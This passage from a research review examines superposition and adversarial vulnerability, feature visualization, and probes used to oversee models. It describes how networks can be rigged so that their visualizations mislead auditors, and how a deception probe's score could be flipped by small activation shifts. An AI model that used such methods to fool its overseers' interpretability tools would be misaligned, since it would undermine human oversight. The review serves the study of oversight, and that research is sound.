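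In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They first trained 30 toy networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks like those of 2022. Networks they then trained adversarially represented fewer features. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

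Making features rarer changes the data as well as the network, so the intervention doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the comparison against their hypothesis. They also found that the amount of superposition doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Networks became less vulnerable when their features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, one feature pushes the other's readout below zero, where it has no effect.

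Stevinson and colleagues gave their toy network a classification task. Each input contained some numerical evidence for every class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence in total. The network had to represent the evidence using fewer activations than there were classes. Because the labeling rule was explicit, the team could recompute the correct answer after every perturbation and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

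The best attack on a network this simple can also be calculated. To move the answer from class A to class B, the attacker changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the directions for B and A. The attacker can therefore make large changes to evidence for a third class. Attacks found by a standard search algorithm closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

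This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without superposition, so an effective search should come close to it. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The control experiments provide stronger evidence. When the network had as many activations as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With only two activations, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When the team forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

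Results from the toy networks also suggest that an attack on one network may fool another because the two arrange their classes similarly. Separately trained networks arranged their classes differently when the pieces of evidence varied independently in the training data, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced almost the same arrangement on every network, and the transfer rate rose to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

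### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same effect in real images by training vision transformers, a common kind of image model, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output, with 2, 3, 5 or 10 activations for the ten classes. They checked whether overlap between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of the eight classes not directly involved. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

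The table gives their results for perturbations that change each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions. Prediction is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the uninvolved classes.

| Width of the narrow layer | Overlap | Prediction | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
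| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap clearly shaped the attacks on the narrowest networks. A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer when the team increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Developers who increase weight decay could therefore increase interference without intending to.

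The last column is harder to reconcile with overlap as the main cause. Widening the layer removed about four-fifths of the overlap between classes, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Of the pictures that each network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack at width 2, and only 15% at width 10. Stevinson and colleagues use the flat results to argue that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures did rise with width. The same results suggest that something other than overlap at the output left the wider networks vulnerable, which could still be overlap in earlier layers that this experiment did not measure.

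Gorton and Lewis examined earlier layers, using SAEs on versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of the ordinary version, even when limited to the same number of active directions. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign that the adversarially trained versions had less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because the test did not rule out other differences that might make activations easier to reconstruct.

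A strong attack also raised the average number of active SAE directions at the last stage of the ordinary network, from 126 on unaltered pictures to 351. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that a strong attack works by slightly changing many overlapping features. It would also fit an attack that strengthened one alien pattern, if the SAE had no direction for that pattern and represented it as a combination of many others.

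### What robust training removes

If fragile features take up space in a network, robust training might reduce superposition by discarding them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested this in the toy network with 100 features and 20 activations. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0, calling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, ordinary training kept all 100.

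Much of this result follows from the set-up. Adversarial training used perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 depending on the sparsity. No weak feature could exceed 0.2, and a perturbation of only 0.5 to 0.7 would erase every weak feature in a typical input. The perturbations were therefore large enough to erase all the weak features but too small to erase a strong one, which had a value of at least 4.7 when present.

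Dropping the weak features also added little to the network's loss. The loss was the squared reconstruction error, so failing to reconstruct a feature 30 times weaker added only 1/900 as much. If robust training had to drop any features to reduce overlap, dropping the weak ones would raise the loss least. The set-up did not guarantee that robust training would drop all 70 at every level of sparsity, or that ordinary training would sometimes keep them all, but it largely determined which features would be dropped first.

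The experiment also doesn't show whether real non-robust features are alien. The toy network had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" meant only that a feature was faint compared with the attack. A faint feature can still be something people recognize, like the frog that appeared when researchers averaged several perturbations. Elimadi describes the set-up as an approximation and acknowledges that the results can depend on the ratio between strong and weak features.

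An earlier experiment in the same work avoided this problem by giving all the features equal strength. Adversarial training again dropped more features than ordinary training. But Elimadi chose the four levels of sparsity because the effect appeared consistently there, so the result doesn't show how general the effect is.

Outside toy networks, robust training does not always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured an "effective" number of features with SAEs. They calculated each SAE direction's share p of the total activation over many inputs, and then

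F = exp( −Σ p log p )

If four directions each account for a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one accounts for 97% and three others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Directions that the network uses rarely or weakly therefore add little to the count. In toy networks with known features, this method's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

The effect of adversarial training depended on task difficulty and network size. When small networks learned to distinguish two classes of digits or clothing, F sometimes doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. The increase in the late layers disappeared when the team cut the network to a quarter of its width.

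These results conflict with the simple prediction that robust networks must represent fewer features. They may not conflict with the ResNet-18 results of Gorton and Lewis, because those networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a harder task to push the same design towards fewer features. The two teams also used different measures, and neither applied both to the same networks.

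A higher feature count does not necessarily mean more harmful interference either. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 point along the two axes, and class 3 points halfway between them. An attack that moves the answer from class 1 to class 2 has no effect on class 3, because class 3 overlaps equally with both and the two effects cancel. If class 3 instead points halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, the same attack affects it strongly. Both cases have the same number of features and dimensions, so they can't be distinguished by counting.

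Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare networks, because its value depends on the SAE. They also leave several patterns unexplained, including cases where mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it. Their findings weaken the claim that robustness requires less superposition, but they don't show that overlap is harmless.

### The case for genuine non-robust features

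A pessimistic argument from 2023 is that networks, at least in vision, learn useful features that are both fragile and uninterpretable. If so, a person might never fully understand an ordinary network in intuitive terms. Methods that depend on human insight would then be a poor foundation for safety, and developers would do better to build networks that are robust and interpretable from the start.

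The relabelling experiments are the strongest support for this view. Its defenders also note that Nakkiran had to design a special attack to produce perturbations that did not transfer, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly exploit real features. Later results from Crawford and colleagues support that inference for larger perturbations but not for the smallest ones.

Further support comes from a mathematical approximation that treats very wide networks as kernel machines, which are simpler models that predict from the similarity between examples. Analysing the data this way reveals patterns that are useful for prediction but mean nothing to people, and the analysis doesn't depend on any particular trained network. The evidence is weak because real networks may not use those patterns.

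The same argument is also a reason to doubt superposition as an explanation. A narrow layer has to hold more information per activation than a wide one. If this crowding caused vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones with similar performance and the same number of parameters. The evidence cited in 2023 suggested the opposite.

Davies objected that superposition makes no such prediction. If two networks learn the same features and have the same number of neurons, they should have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. Davies also questioned how genuine non-robust features would explain the advantage of deep, narrow networks. Given the toy results, Davies argued, superposition could plausibly explain how adversarial examples can be both very common and bugs. The reply was that crowding within a single layer still matters.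 Settling this would require measuring overlap in each layer of both kinds of network, since we can't tell from a network's shape how many features each layer holds.

Another dispute concerned the 2022 experiments' measure of superposition, the sum of the squared weights. In many networks, doubling the weights would quadruple this figure without changing any classification. But the toy networks used the same weights to compress and reconstruct their inputs, so doubling them would have ruined the reconstruction. The measure is therefore reasonable for those toy networks but doesn't carry over to ordinary ones.

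The argument is weakest where it moves from "fragile" to "uninterpretable". The relabelling experiments don't show that the patterns are impossible to name. Many of the superposition experiments came after 2023, and those on toy networks now provide more than correlational evidence. But toy networks are very different from an ordinary image classifier, and Shi and colleagues consider the importance of superposition in general deep networks unresolved.

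### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the well-known facts about adversarial examples fit both explanations. The table compares the two, and its overlap column largely follows Gorton and Lewis.

| Observation | If networks use alien features | If familiar features overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations look like noise | The patterns match no human concept | The perturbation mixes many unrelated features |
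| Attacks transfer between networks | The networks learn the same patterns from similar data | The networks arrange their features in similar ways |
| Robust training lowers accuracy | The network gives up useful patterns | The network has room for fewer features |
| Robust networks are easier to interpret | More of what remains is familiar | Each unit responds to fewer unrelated things |

The relabelling results are harder to explain by overlap. A perturbation made of brick, sky and lettering would teach a new network nothing about real frogs. Overlap explains the results better if the features that interfere with "frog", such as wet leaves or mottled green skin, also tend to occur with frogs. Stevinson and colleagues found some support for this in image classifiers, where similar classes such as cat and dog had directions close together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain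 interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not repeat the relabelling experiment to check.

One test would be to identify the nameable features that a perturbation strengthens, remove those that normally accompany the target class, and train a new network on what is left. If the network can no longer recognise the class, familiar features probably carried the information. If it still can, and the decomposition into features was good, the perturbation must have contained something the named features missed.

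Another test would be to reduce feature overlap throughout a large classifier while keeping the training data the same. The network could still learn fragile patterns from the data, but attacks that depend on interference should become harder. Making the network wider would not be enough, because a larger network may also learn more features, which could then overlap just as much. Gorton and Lewis had no method for controlling superposition in real networks, and Stevinson and colleagues controlled it only at the output, by adding narrow layers.

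There is even less evidence for language models. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) describes very little earlier empirical work on what overlapping features mean for their safety. Its experiments manipulate features that interfere with a target but are unrelated to it in meaning, and measure the effect on the target. This tests the mechanism more directly than changing a prompt and observing the answer. But a feature that responds to interference may be only one of several causes of a model's errors.

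SAEs offer a more direct way to look for missing features. In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues attacked CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text, and replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. If the harmful part of a perturbation lay outside the SAE's dictionary, the reconstruction should have removed it and restored the correct answer. But accuracy on successfully attacked pictures rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% at the first three of the four layers tested, and to 11% at the last. On the original pictures, accuracy stayed at 99% at the first three layers and fell to 86% at the last.

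The dictionary therefore captured most of what made the attacks work, which gives some hope that a better decomposition could explain them. But it contained 49,152 directions for 768 activations, so it could probably rebuild an unfamiliar pattern from many small pieces. To support the overlap explanation, researchers would need to show that people can name the directions an attack activates and that the overlaps between those directions predict the damage.

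## Feature visualization and the conflict between meaningful and faithful

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from the relabelling experiments that no explanation of a model that relies on non-robust features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the model computes. They also criticise the common practice of building assumptions, or "priors", into explanation methods to favour results people can recognise, because these priors may hide features that the model uses to predict.

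Their conclusion is the strongest form of premise 2. Feature visualization is a good test case because its pictures often look meaningful and researchers can check whether they are also faithful. All the evidence below comes from image models.

### What the claim requires

The argument has three steps. First, the model's output depends partly on non-robust features. Second, a faithful explanation must include everything the output depends on. Third, people cannot understand non-robust features, so they cannot fully understand a faithful explanation. The second step is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that a faithful explanation has to be complete.

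The earlier classifier with 101 inputs, which depends mainly on its hundred weak clues, shows how much an incomplete explanation can miss. Suppose people can perceive only the strong clue, and someone explains the classifier by saying that it follows that clue. This explanation predicts the classifier's output about 90% of the time on ordinary inputs, but only about 14% of the time under the attack that shifts every number by 0.4. It is wrong about the main cause in both cases, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs hides the error.

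One could avoid the error by reporting how much the strong clue adds to the score and attributing the rest to patterns that no one has named. This more modest explanation would be understandable and true, though incomplete. Separating the contributions is easy for a weighted sum but much harder for a deep network, where one feature's effect can depend on another feature.

Narrow questions can also have faithful answers. A hospital might want to know whether a classifier uses a marker printed at the edge of its X-rays. Staff could cover the marker and record how the output changes, without having to explain anything else the classifier does.

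Claims of absence are much harder to support. A single overlooked pattern can falsify the claim that a classifier uses only anatomy, or that a model has no feature for deception. An overseer who wants to certify such a claim needs a complete account of the model, and that account cannot be both meaningful and faithful if the model uses patterns that people cannot understand. For other explanations, the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues is too strong. A partial explanation can be faithful about what it covers, provided that people know it is partial. But nothing in a feature visualization indicates that it is partial or what is missing.

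### How a visualization becomes legible

Feature visualization uses nearly the same procedure as an adversarial attack. If R(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on a picture x, and x₀ is the starting picture, the aim is to find

max over δ of R(x₀ + δ)

At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, then adjusts all the pixels to increase it. Unlike an attack, plain feature visualization can target any unit and sets no limit on the size of δ.

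On an ordinary network, the result is mostly noise, although *Feature Visualization* reports that something recognisable also tends to appear if the process runs long enough. Part of the noise seems to come from two common operations in image networks: strided convolution, which moves a filter across the picture several pixels at a time, and pooling, which merges neighbouring values. Both leave checkerboard patterns in the calculated pixel changes. A noisy result is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects a pattern in real photographs that people can't see.

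*Feature Visualization* groups the constraints that make pictures look more natural, called regularisers, into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, for example by blurring the picture at every step. They also suppress real edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the picture slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit afterwards.
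- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real pictures, to keep the result realistic. They produce the most lifelike images, but it can be unclear which model a detail came from.

Suppose a unit responds both to fur and to a faint speckle. A frequency penalty may remove the speckle and leave a clear picture of fur. That picture is misleading if the speckle accompanies fur in real photographs and causes most of the unit's activation on them, but removing the speckle makes the picture more useful if it rarely occurs in real photographs. The picture could look the same in both cases, so its clarity doesn't show whether the penalty removed a distraction or the main cause of the activation.

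Random transformations may also leave some non-robust features in place, since most of the ordinary attacks that Crawford and colleagues tested survived similar changes.

Even a legible picture of a familiar feature can mislead. One unit in GoogLeNet produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers generated several more images for the same unit, using an objective that favoured differences among them. Some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, so no single picture could have represented it well.

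### Pictures from robust networks

If non-robust features cause the noise, a network that relies on them less should produce clearer pictures without a regularizer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested this by visualizing units in the last layer before the class scores, in both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The tests used a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, and results on the full dataset were nearly identical.

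The ordinary network produced images that looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting picture. The robust network produced recognisable patterns. Each unit gave the same pattern from different starting pictures, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. The team could add a feature such as stripes to a photograph and leave the rest recognisable by stopping the process early.

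Engstrom and colleagues also tested the whole layer by altering a source picture until its activations nearly matched those of an unrelated target picture. The altered picture often still looked like the source with the ordinary network, but came to resemble the target with the robust one. This worked even for targets from classes the robust network had never seen in training.

The team then limited how far the source picture could change. A small change was enough to make the ordinary network's activations match the target's, but the robust network's could match only when the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. Adversarial training had therefore also affected the network's response to perturbations larger than those it was trained on.

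This experiment is better evidence for the conflict than the noisy visualizations. An ordinary network can have almost the same activations for two pictures that no person would confuse, so an explanation that relies on those activations may not match anything visible. But a search produced the altered pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary photographs cause such a mismatch.

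Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a way to put a human prior into the model, whereas other methods put it into the explanation. The advantage is that the visualizations then reflect the model being explained. But an overseer who has to approve an ordinary network can't rely on clear visualizations of a robust one, because the two networks may have learned different features. The team also judged the visualizations by eye and did not test whether they helped people predict what a unit would do.

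### Visualizations detached from behaviour

A clear picture may have little to do with how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal definition approaches this from the other side. If m(u) is the visualization of unit u, the method m is unreliable if there are two units u and v such that

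m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently

"Don't Trust Your Eyes" (Geirhos et al., 2023) shows that people with access to a network can make its feature visualizations misleading. The researchers added a small circuit to GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, that detected whether an input was a natural photograph or a synthetic visualization. A unit for feathers still responded to feathers in photographs, but during visualization it behaved like a different unit and produced a picture of something else. The researchers could shuffle the visualizations for the whole last layer or replace one with the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

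A second method, which needed no such detector, relied on visualizations activating units far more strongly than photographs do. The team added components that stayed inactive at the activation levels photographs produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

These demonstrations matter most when an auditor depends on a model that someone else built. A company could in principle hide a feature from a regulator who relied on visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues do not claim that this is likely. They present the manipulated networks mainly as proof that a network's visualizations can fail to match its behaviour.

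They then looked for a similar separation in an unmodified GoogLeNet. They chose units in the last layer because each one corresponds to a known class. For ten classes, they compared how each earlier layer responded to the class's visualizations and to photographs of the same class. They measured similarity with a rank correlation, which is high when the same activations are relatively strong for both pictures.

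The team rescaled the similarity scores so that 1 was the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0. In a typical middle layer, a synthetic image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose in the last third, as it had to at some point for both kinds of picture to activate the same final unit.

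Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its simplest details, such as edges and colours, but argue that the network should process the two similarly in its middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

The result is a serious warning, but it doesn't show what causes the difference. A visualization may repeat an ear or a patch of fur across the whole picture, without the usual background. Because the comparison covers every position in a layer, an unusual layout could lower the score even if each ear activated the right units. Non-robust patterns could also lower it, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. It covered only one network and ten classes.

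### What a unit's extremes reveal

Better regularisers might make visualizations look more like photographs, but a picture that maximises a unit's activation would still show only one extreme of the unit's behaviour. An overseer needs to know how the unit behaves on all other inputs.

Geirhos and colleagues made this precise by treating a unit as a function f that turns a picture into a number between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization gives the viewer the pictures with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two values. The viewer then uses some rule to predict f(x) for other pictures.

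One rule is always available. The viewer can guess halfway between the lowest and highest values, and this guess is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. The main theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same visualization for which, on some picture, the rule's error is at least

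(highest value of f′ − lowest value of f′) / 2

The proof uses simple functions. Suppose two units each take a single number between 0 and 1, with their lowest activation at input 0 and their highest at input 1. The first stays at its lowest value until 0.5 and then rises steadily, while the second rises steadily until 0.5 and then stays at its highest value. Both have the same extremes, but at 0.5 they differ by the entire range, so any single prediction for that point must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

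A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot be sure whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. Both results hold for networks trained to minimise their average error and for functions that only rise or only fall. The viewer is guaranteed to predict activations perfectly for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number, which are far simpler than any unit in an image classifier.

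These worst-case results establish that a misleading alternative exists for every unit. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how likely such alternatives are in trained networks. A viewer may also know more about a unit than its two extremes, for instance from ordinary photographs that activate it to different degrees.

The theorems do not depend on non-robust features. For example, one unit might respond to any trace of fur and another only to thick fur. A viewer could understand both features and still confuse the two units. Feature visualization could therefore fail as an explanation even if premise 1 were false.

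Limiting how quickly a unit's activation can change may help, but only if the limit is strict. If the activation can change at least twice as steeply as the average slope between the unit's two extreme pictures, the second theorem still applies. Adversarial training discourages abrupt changes near the training pictures but doesn't guarantee a limit that strict everywhere. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) studies image models whose output can never change by more than their input does, and links their robustness to explanations that agree better with human reasoning.

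Preliminary evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase in the unit's activation turned during visualization. People predicted a unit's behaviour better when the direction turned less in the first few steps, with a correlation of −0.36. The relationship weakened when the team included later steps, and another measure of simplicity showed no significant relationship.

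### How well people predict a unit's behaviour

Worst-case theorems do not rule out that feature visualizations help people in practice. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether they do with more than 1,900 participants and nine models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The images were either synthetic visualizations or natural photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

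With natural examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. With synthetic images, they did significantly better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one. They also did better on the robust network than on any other model except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had developed most of the visualization methods. So the clearer pictures that Engstrom and colleagues found did help people, but natural examples helped far more, even for the robust network.

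Much of this success depended on the test being easy. At first, the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply with natural examples and fell close to chance with synthetic images. People had learned something about the unit's extreme responses but little about its more moderate ones. The robust network was not tested this way, so its advantage may not extend to the harder test.

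People can also score above chance on the two-choice task without working out what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which should have carried almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the two answers.

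Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models. The ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, at 83% to the transformer's 80%, but it was only 23 points above its own baseline, while the transformer was 27 points above its baseline. The same problem could affect the comparison between natural and synthetic images, because the weakly activating examples in the synthetic condition were also synthetic and may have been harder to use for ruling out an answer. No one has measured the baselines for the robust network, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

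Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They used SAEs to find features in six vision transformers and selected those that mattered most to the models' predictions. Participants saw a synthetic visualization of a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words.

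Two of the models were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data and reuse for many tasks. The table gives the results for the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. A clicking score of 50 is chance level. Plausibility measures how well the descriptions match the images, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

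| Model | Training | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Photographs without labels | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Photographs without labels | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Photographs with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
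| SigLIP | Photographs with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained with labels, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between these scores and how well the models classified photographs, divided them into regions or grouped the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

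That conclusion is stronger than six models can support. With so few models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlations with classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and one correlation with the segmentation task reached −0.77. More capable models might well be harder to interpret, and this study would probably have missed a moderate effect. The study does give good reason not to expect interpretability to improve on its own as models become more capable.

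Features that were active in a small, well-defined part of the image were the easiest to understand. Across the six models, this property correlated with the clicking score (0.91) and with plausibility (0.99). Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. A simpler possibility is that these models' features cover larger areas and are harder to point to. The study included no adversarially trained models and did not measure fragility, so it can't show whether non-robust features made the foundation models harder to understand.

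Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement. The differences in average confidence were small, and the comparison covered only six models. Still, overseers should treat their own confidence about what a feature represents as weak evidence. Fel was similarly cautious about heatmaps that mark the parts of a picture behind a decision. In user tests, the heatmaps helped people find biases in simple cases but were little help in complex ones.

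### Whether natural examples escape the problem

Natural photographs avoid several of these difficulties. They need no regulariser, and they pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are natural inputs. They also helped people more in the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues. But a photograph contains many things, and the one that activates the unit may not be the one the viewer notices.

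In the example with 101 inputs, suppose a unit averages the hundred weak clues and ignores the strong one. Nearly all the examples that activate the unit most have the label +1, and the strong clue matches the label 90% of the time. A viewer who can perceive only the strong clue would therefore see it point to +1 in about eight of the nine most activating examples, and in only about one of the nine least activating ones. The viewer would naturally conclude that the unit detects the strong clue, even though that clue has no effect on it.

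The two-choice test would not reveal the mistake. If the viewer used the strong clue to choose between a strongly and a weakly activating input, and guessed whenever the clue was the same in both, they would be right 90% of the time, which is higher than people's average score with natural examples in the real experiment. A high score shows that a person can predict when a unit will be active on familiar kinds of input, but not that they know what activates it.

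For this unit, plain optimisation would instead raise all hundred weak clues and leave the strong one unchanged, producing an image that is accurate but looks like noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, a main reason to synthesise images is to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Here, though, people can't read the faithful image, and the examples they can read are misleading, which is the conflict that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

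Geirhos and colleagues note that their method could also make the natural photographs that most activate a unit misleading, and that their theorems extend to explanations made up of several such photographs. Two units can share the same top ten photographs and still respond differently to most others.

It is not known how often ordinary networks mislead viewers in this way. Neither the relabelling experiments nor the human studies measured how much unseen patterns contribute to a unit's response to its top photographs.

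Researchers could test it by editing the photographs. For a unit that seems to detect fur, they could replace the fur with another texture and measure the activation again. If the activation stayed high, visible fur was not the main cause. However, an animal with the wrong texture is an unusual picture and may affect the unit for other reasons. Researchers could also search for a tiny perturbation that removed the activation but left the fur looking the same. Finding one would be harder to interpret, because the perturbation might have erased an invisible cause or added interference from unrelated features.

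For some purposes, it may be enough to know when a unit is active. If fur and speckle always occur together, a person who attributes the activation to fur will make correct predictions. Those predictions become unreliable when a new camera or heavier compression removes the speckle but leaves the fur. Mouton and colleagues found that ordinary medical classifiers lost much of their accuracy under such changes. An overseer could not detect the problem from the original examples, because they all contained both fur and speckle.

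## Probes and sparse autoencoders: when a readout tracks what the model uses

Probes and SAEs give an overseer numbers, such as a score for deception or a list of labeled active directions, rather than the pictures to interpret that feature visualization gives. These readouts can do well on test data and still fail to track what drives the model's output. Most of the evidence comes from language models, with a few results from image models.

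### Four claims behind one readout

Suppose a probe for deception correctly classifies 98% of the answers held out from its training. An overseer might take that result as support for any of four claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded from the activations | Accuracy on held-out examples | The model may ignore the information |
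| The model uses the concept | Intervention: change the activations and observe the output | The change may act through something other than the concept |
| The readout means the same on new inputs | Accuracy on data that differ from the training data | Other kinds of new input may still break it |
| Nothing else important is left out | Reconstruction error, and ablation, which removes part of the activations to see whether the output changes | The omitted part may matter on inputs nobody tried |

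The 98% measures only how well the concept can be decoded. A model's activations may record the length of a question even if length has no effect on the answer. A model may also use a concept in a form that a simple probe cannot decode.

### A probe is also a classifier

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

If the score s is above zero, the probe classifies the concept as present. Developers set the weights by training on labelled examples, so a probe can depend on non-robust features for the same reason an image classifier can. The model itself might not use those features.

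The arithmetic of small changes also carries over. Take a probe over 4,096 activations whose weights all have the same size and together form a vector of length 1. Each weight is then 1/√4096, or 1/64, in size. If every activation moves by 0.01 in the worst direction, the score shifts by

4,096 × 0.01 × 1/64 = 0.64

With random signs, the typical shift is only about 0.01, so the worst case is 64 times larger.

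A shift of 0.64 would flip a typical case if honest and deceptive answers scored about 0.5 on either side of zero, but not if they scored 5 on either side. Equal weights are the worst case for this kind of change, and a probe with all its weight on one activation would shift by only 0.01. People who write prompts can change activations only by changing words, and a changed word may move the activations by much more than 0.01 or in a direction that doesn't affect the probe's score.

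With 4,096 activations and 500 training examples, some linear probe can nearly always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on held-out data exposes this kind of overfitting, but not a probe's reliance on a cue that accompanies the concept in both the training and test data.

Probes for truth seem to have had this problem. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes fail on changes as simple as negation, and Marks and Tegmark suggested that they may have found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data. For example, a probe could score well on simple statements by measuring how strongly two words are associated, but it would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" similar scores.

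### Probes on unfamiliar data

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict when a language model's answers are unreliable. They made the training data progressively less like the test data while keeping the amount constant. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of short-answer questions. A score of 1 means the readout ranks answers as well as possible, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The last column gives the probability the model assigned to its own answer, a baseline that needs no training.

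| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
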